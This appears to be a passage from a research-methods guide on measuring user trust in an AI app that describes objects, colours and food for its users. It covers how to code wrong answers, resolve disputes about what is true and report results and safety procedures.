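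People may give a wrong answer a high rating because they didn't notice the error, because it didn't matter to them, or because they wanted to please the researchers. The log helps to separate these cases. If a man cooked a meal at a wrong temperature given by the app, he probably missed the error. If he only wanted to know which of two tins was soup, and the app got the flavour wrong, the answer still served his purpose. The coders should still mark the flavour as wrong, but the team can class the error as harmless. A missed error in an answer about medicine or allergies is a safety problem, however much people like the app.

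In the joint display, 45 of the 60 answers about finding objects were correct, but people had high trust in only 24 of the correct ones. Retraining the model to recognise objects better would do little to raise trust in the other 21, which were already correct. The interviews suggest giving directions from the user's hand or body instead. Low trust in correct answers can also come from an earlier mistake, so the interviewer should ask when the doubts began.

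*Users and auditors disagree about what is true.* An auditor may judge from a photo that an app correctly called a jumper green, while the participant says it is blue. The photo may have been taken under yellow light, or someone may have told the participant the wrong colour, so the team should not automatically side with either person. It can ask for a photo in daylight or check the shop's description. For packaged food, it can check the barcode or buy the same product. If the facts stay unclear, the team should mark the answer as undetermined and calculate the results with it counted as correct and then as wrong.

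A few such cases can change the results a lot. If 10 of the 30 trusted "wrong" answers in the invented example turned out to be right, people would have trusted 50 percent of the wrong answers (20 of 40) instead of 60 percent. The share of trusted answers that were wrong would fall from 20 to 13 percent.

Some disputes are about standards rather than facts, such as whether a description of a snack bar can leave out the almonds. People who would rely on such descriptions should settle these disputes, preferably before the study starts.

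### What to publish

The team should report the full trust table as counts, so that readers can calculate either percentage. It should list unrated answers and unanswerable questions separately, name the model version, and report how many verdicts changed after it heard from participants. If the team removed photos for privacy, it should report how many and whether the coders had already scored them.

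Readers also need to know how a study handled safety. More than half of the self-harm studies in the systematic review gave no detailed account of their safety procedures. Researchers testing an AI tool could publish how many answers about medicine and food they flagged, how long they took to reach each participant, and how many participants had already acted on a wrong answer.
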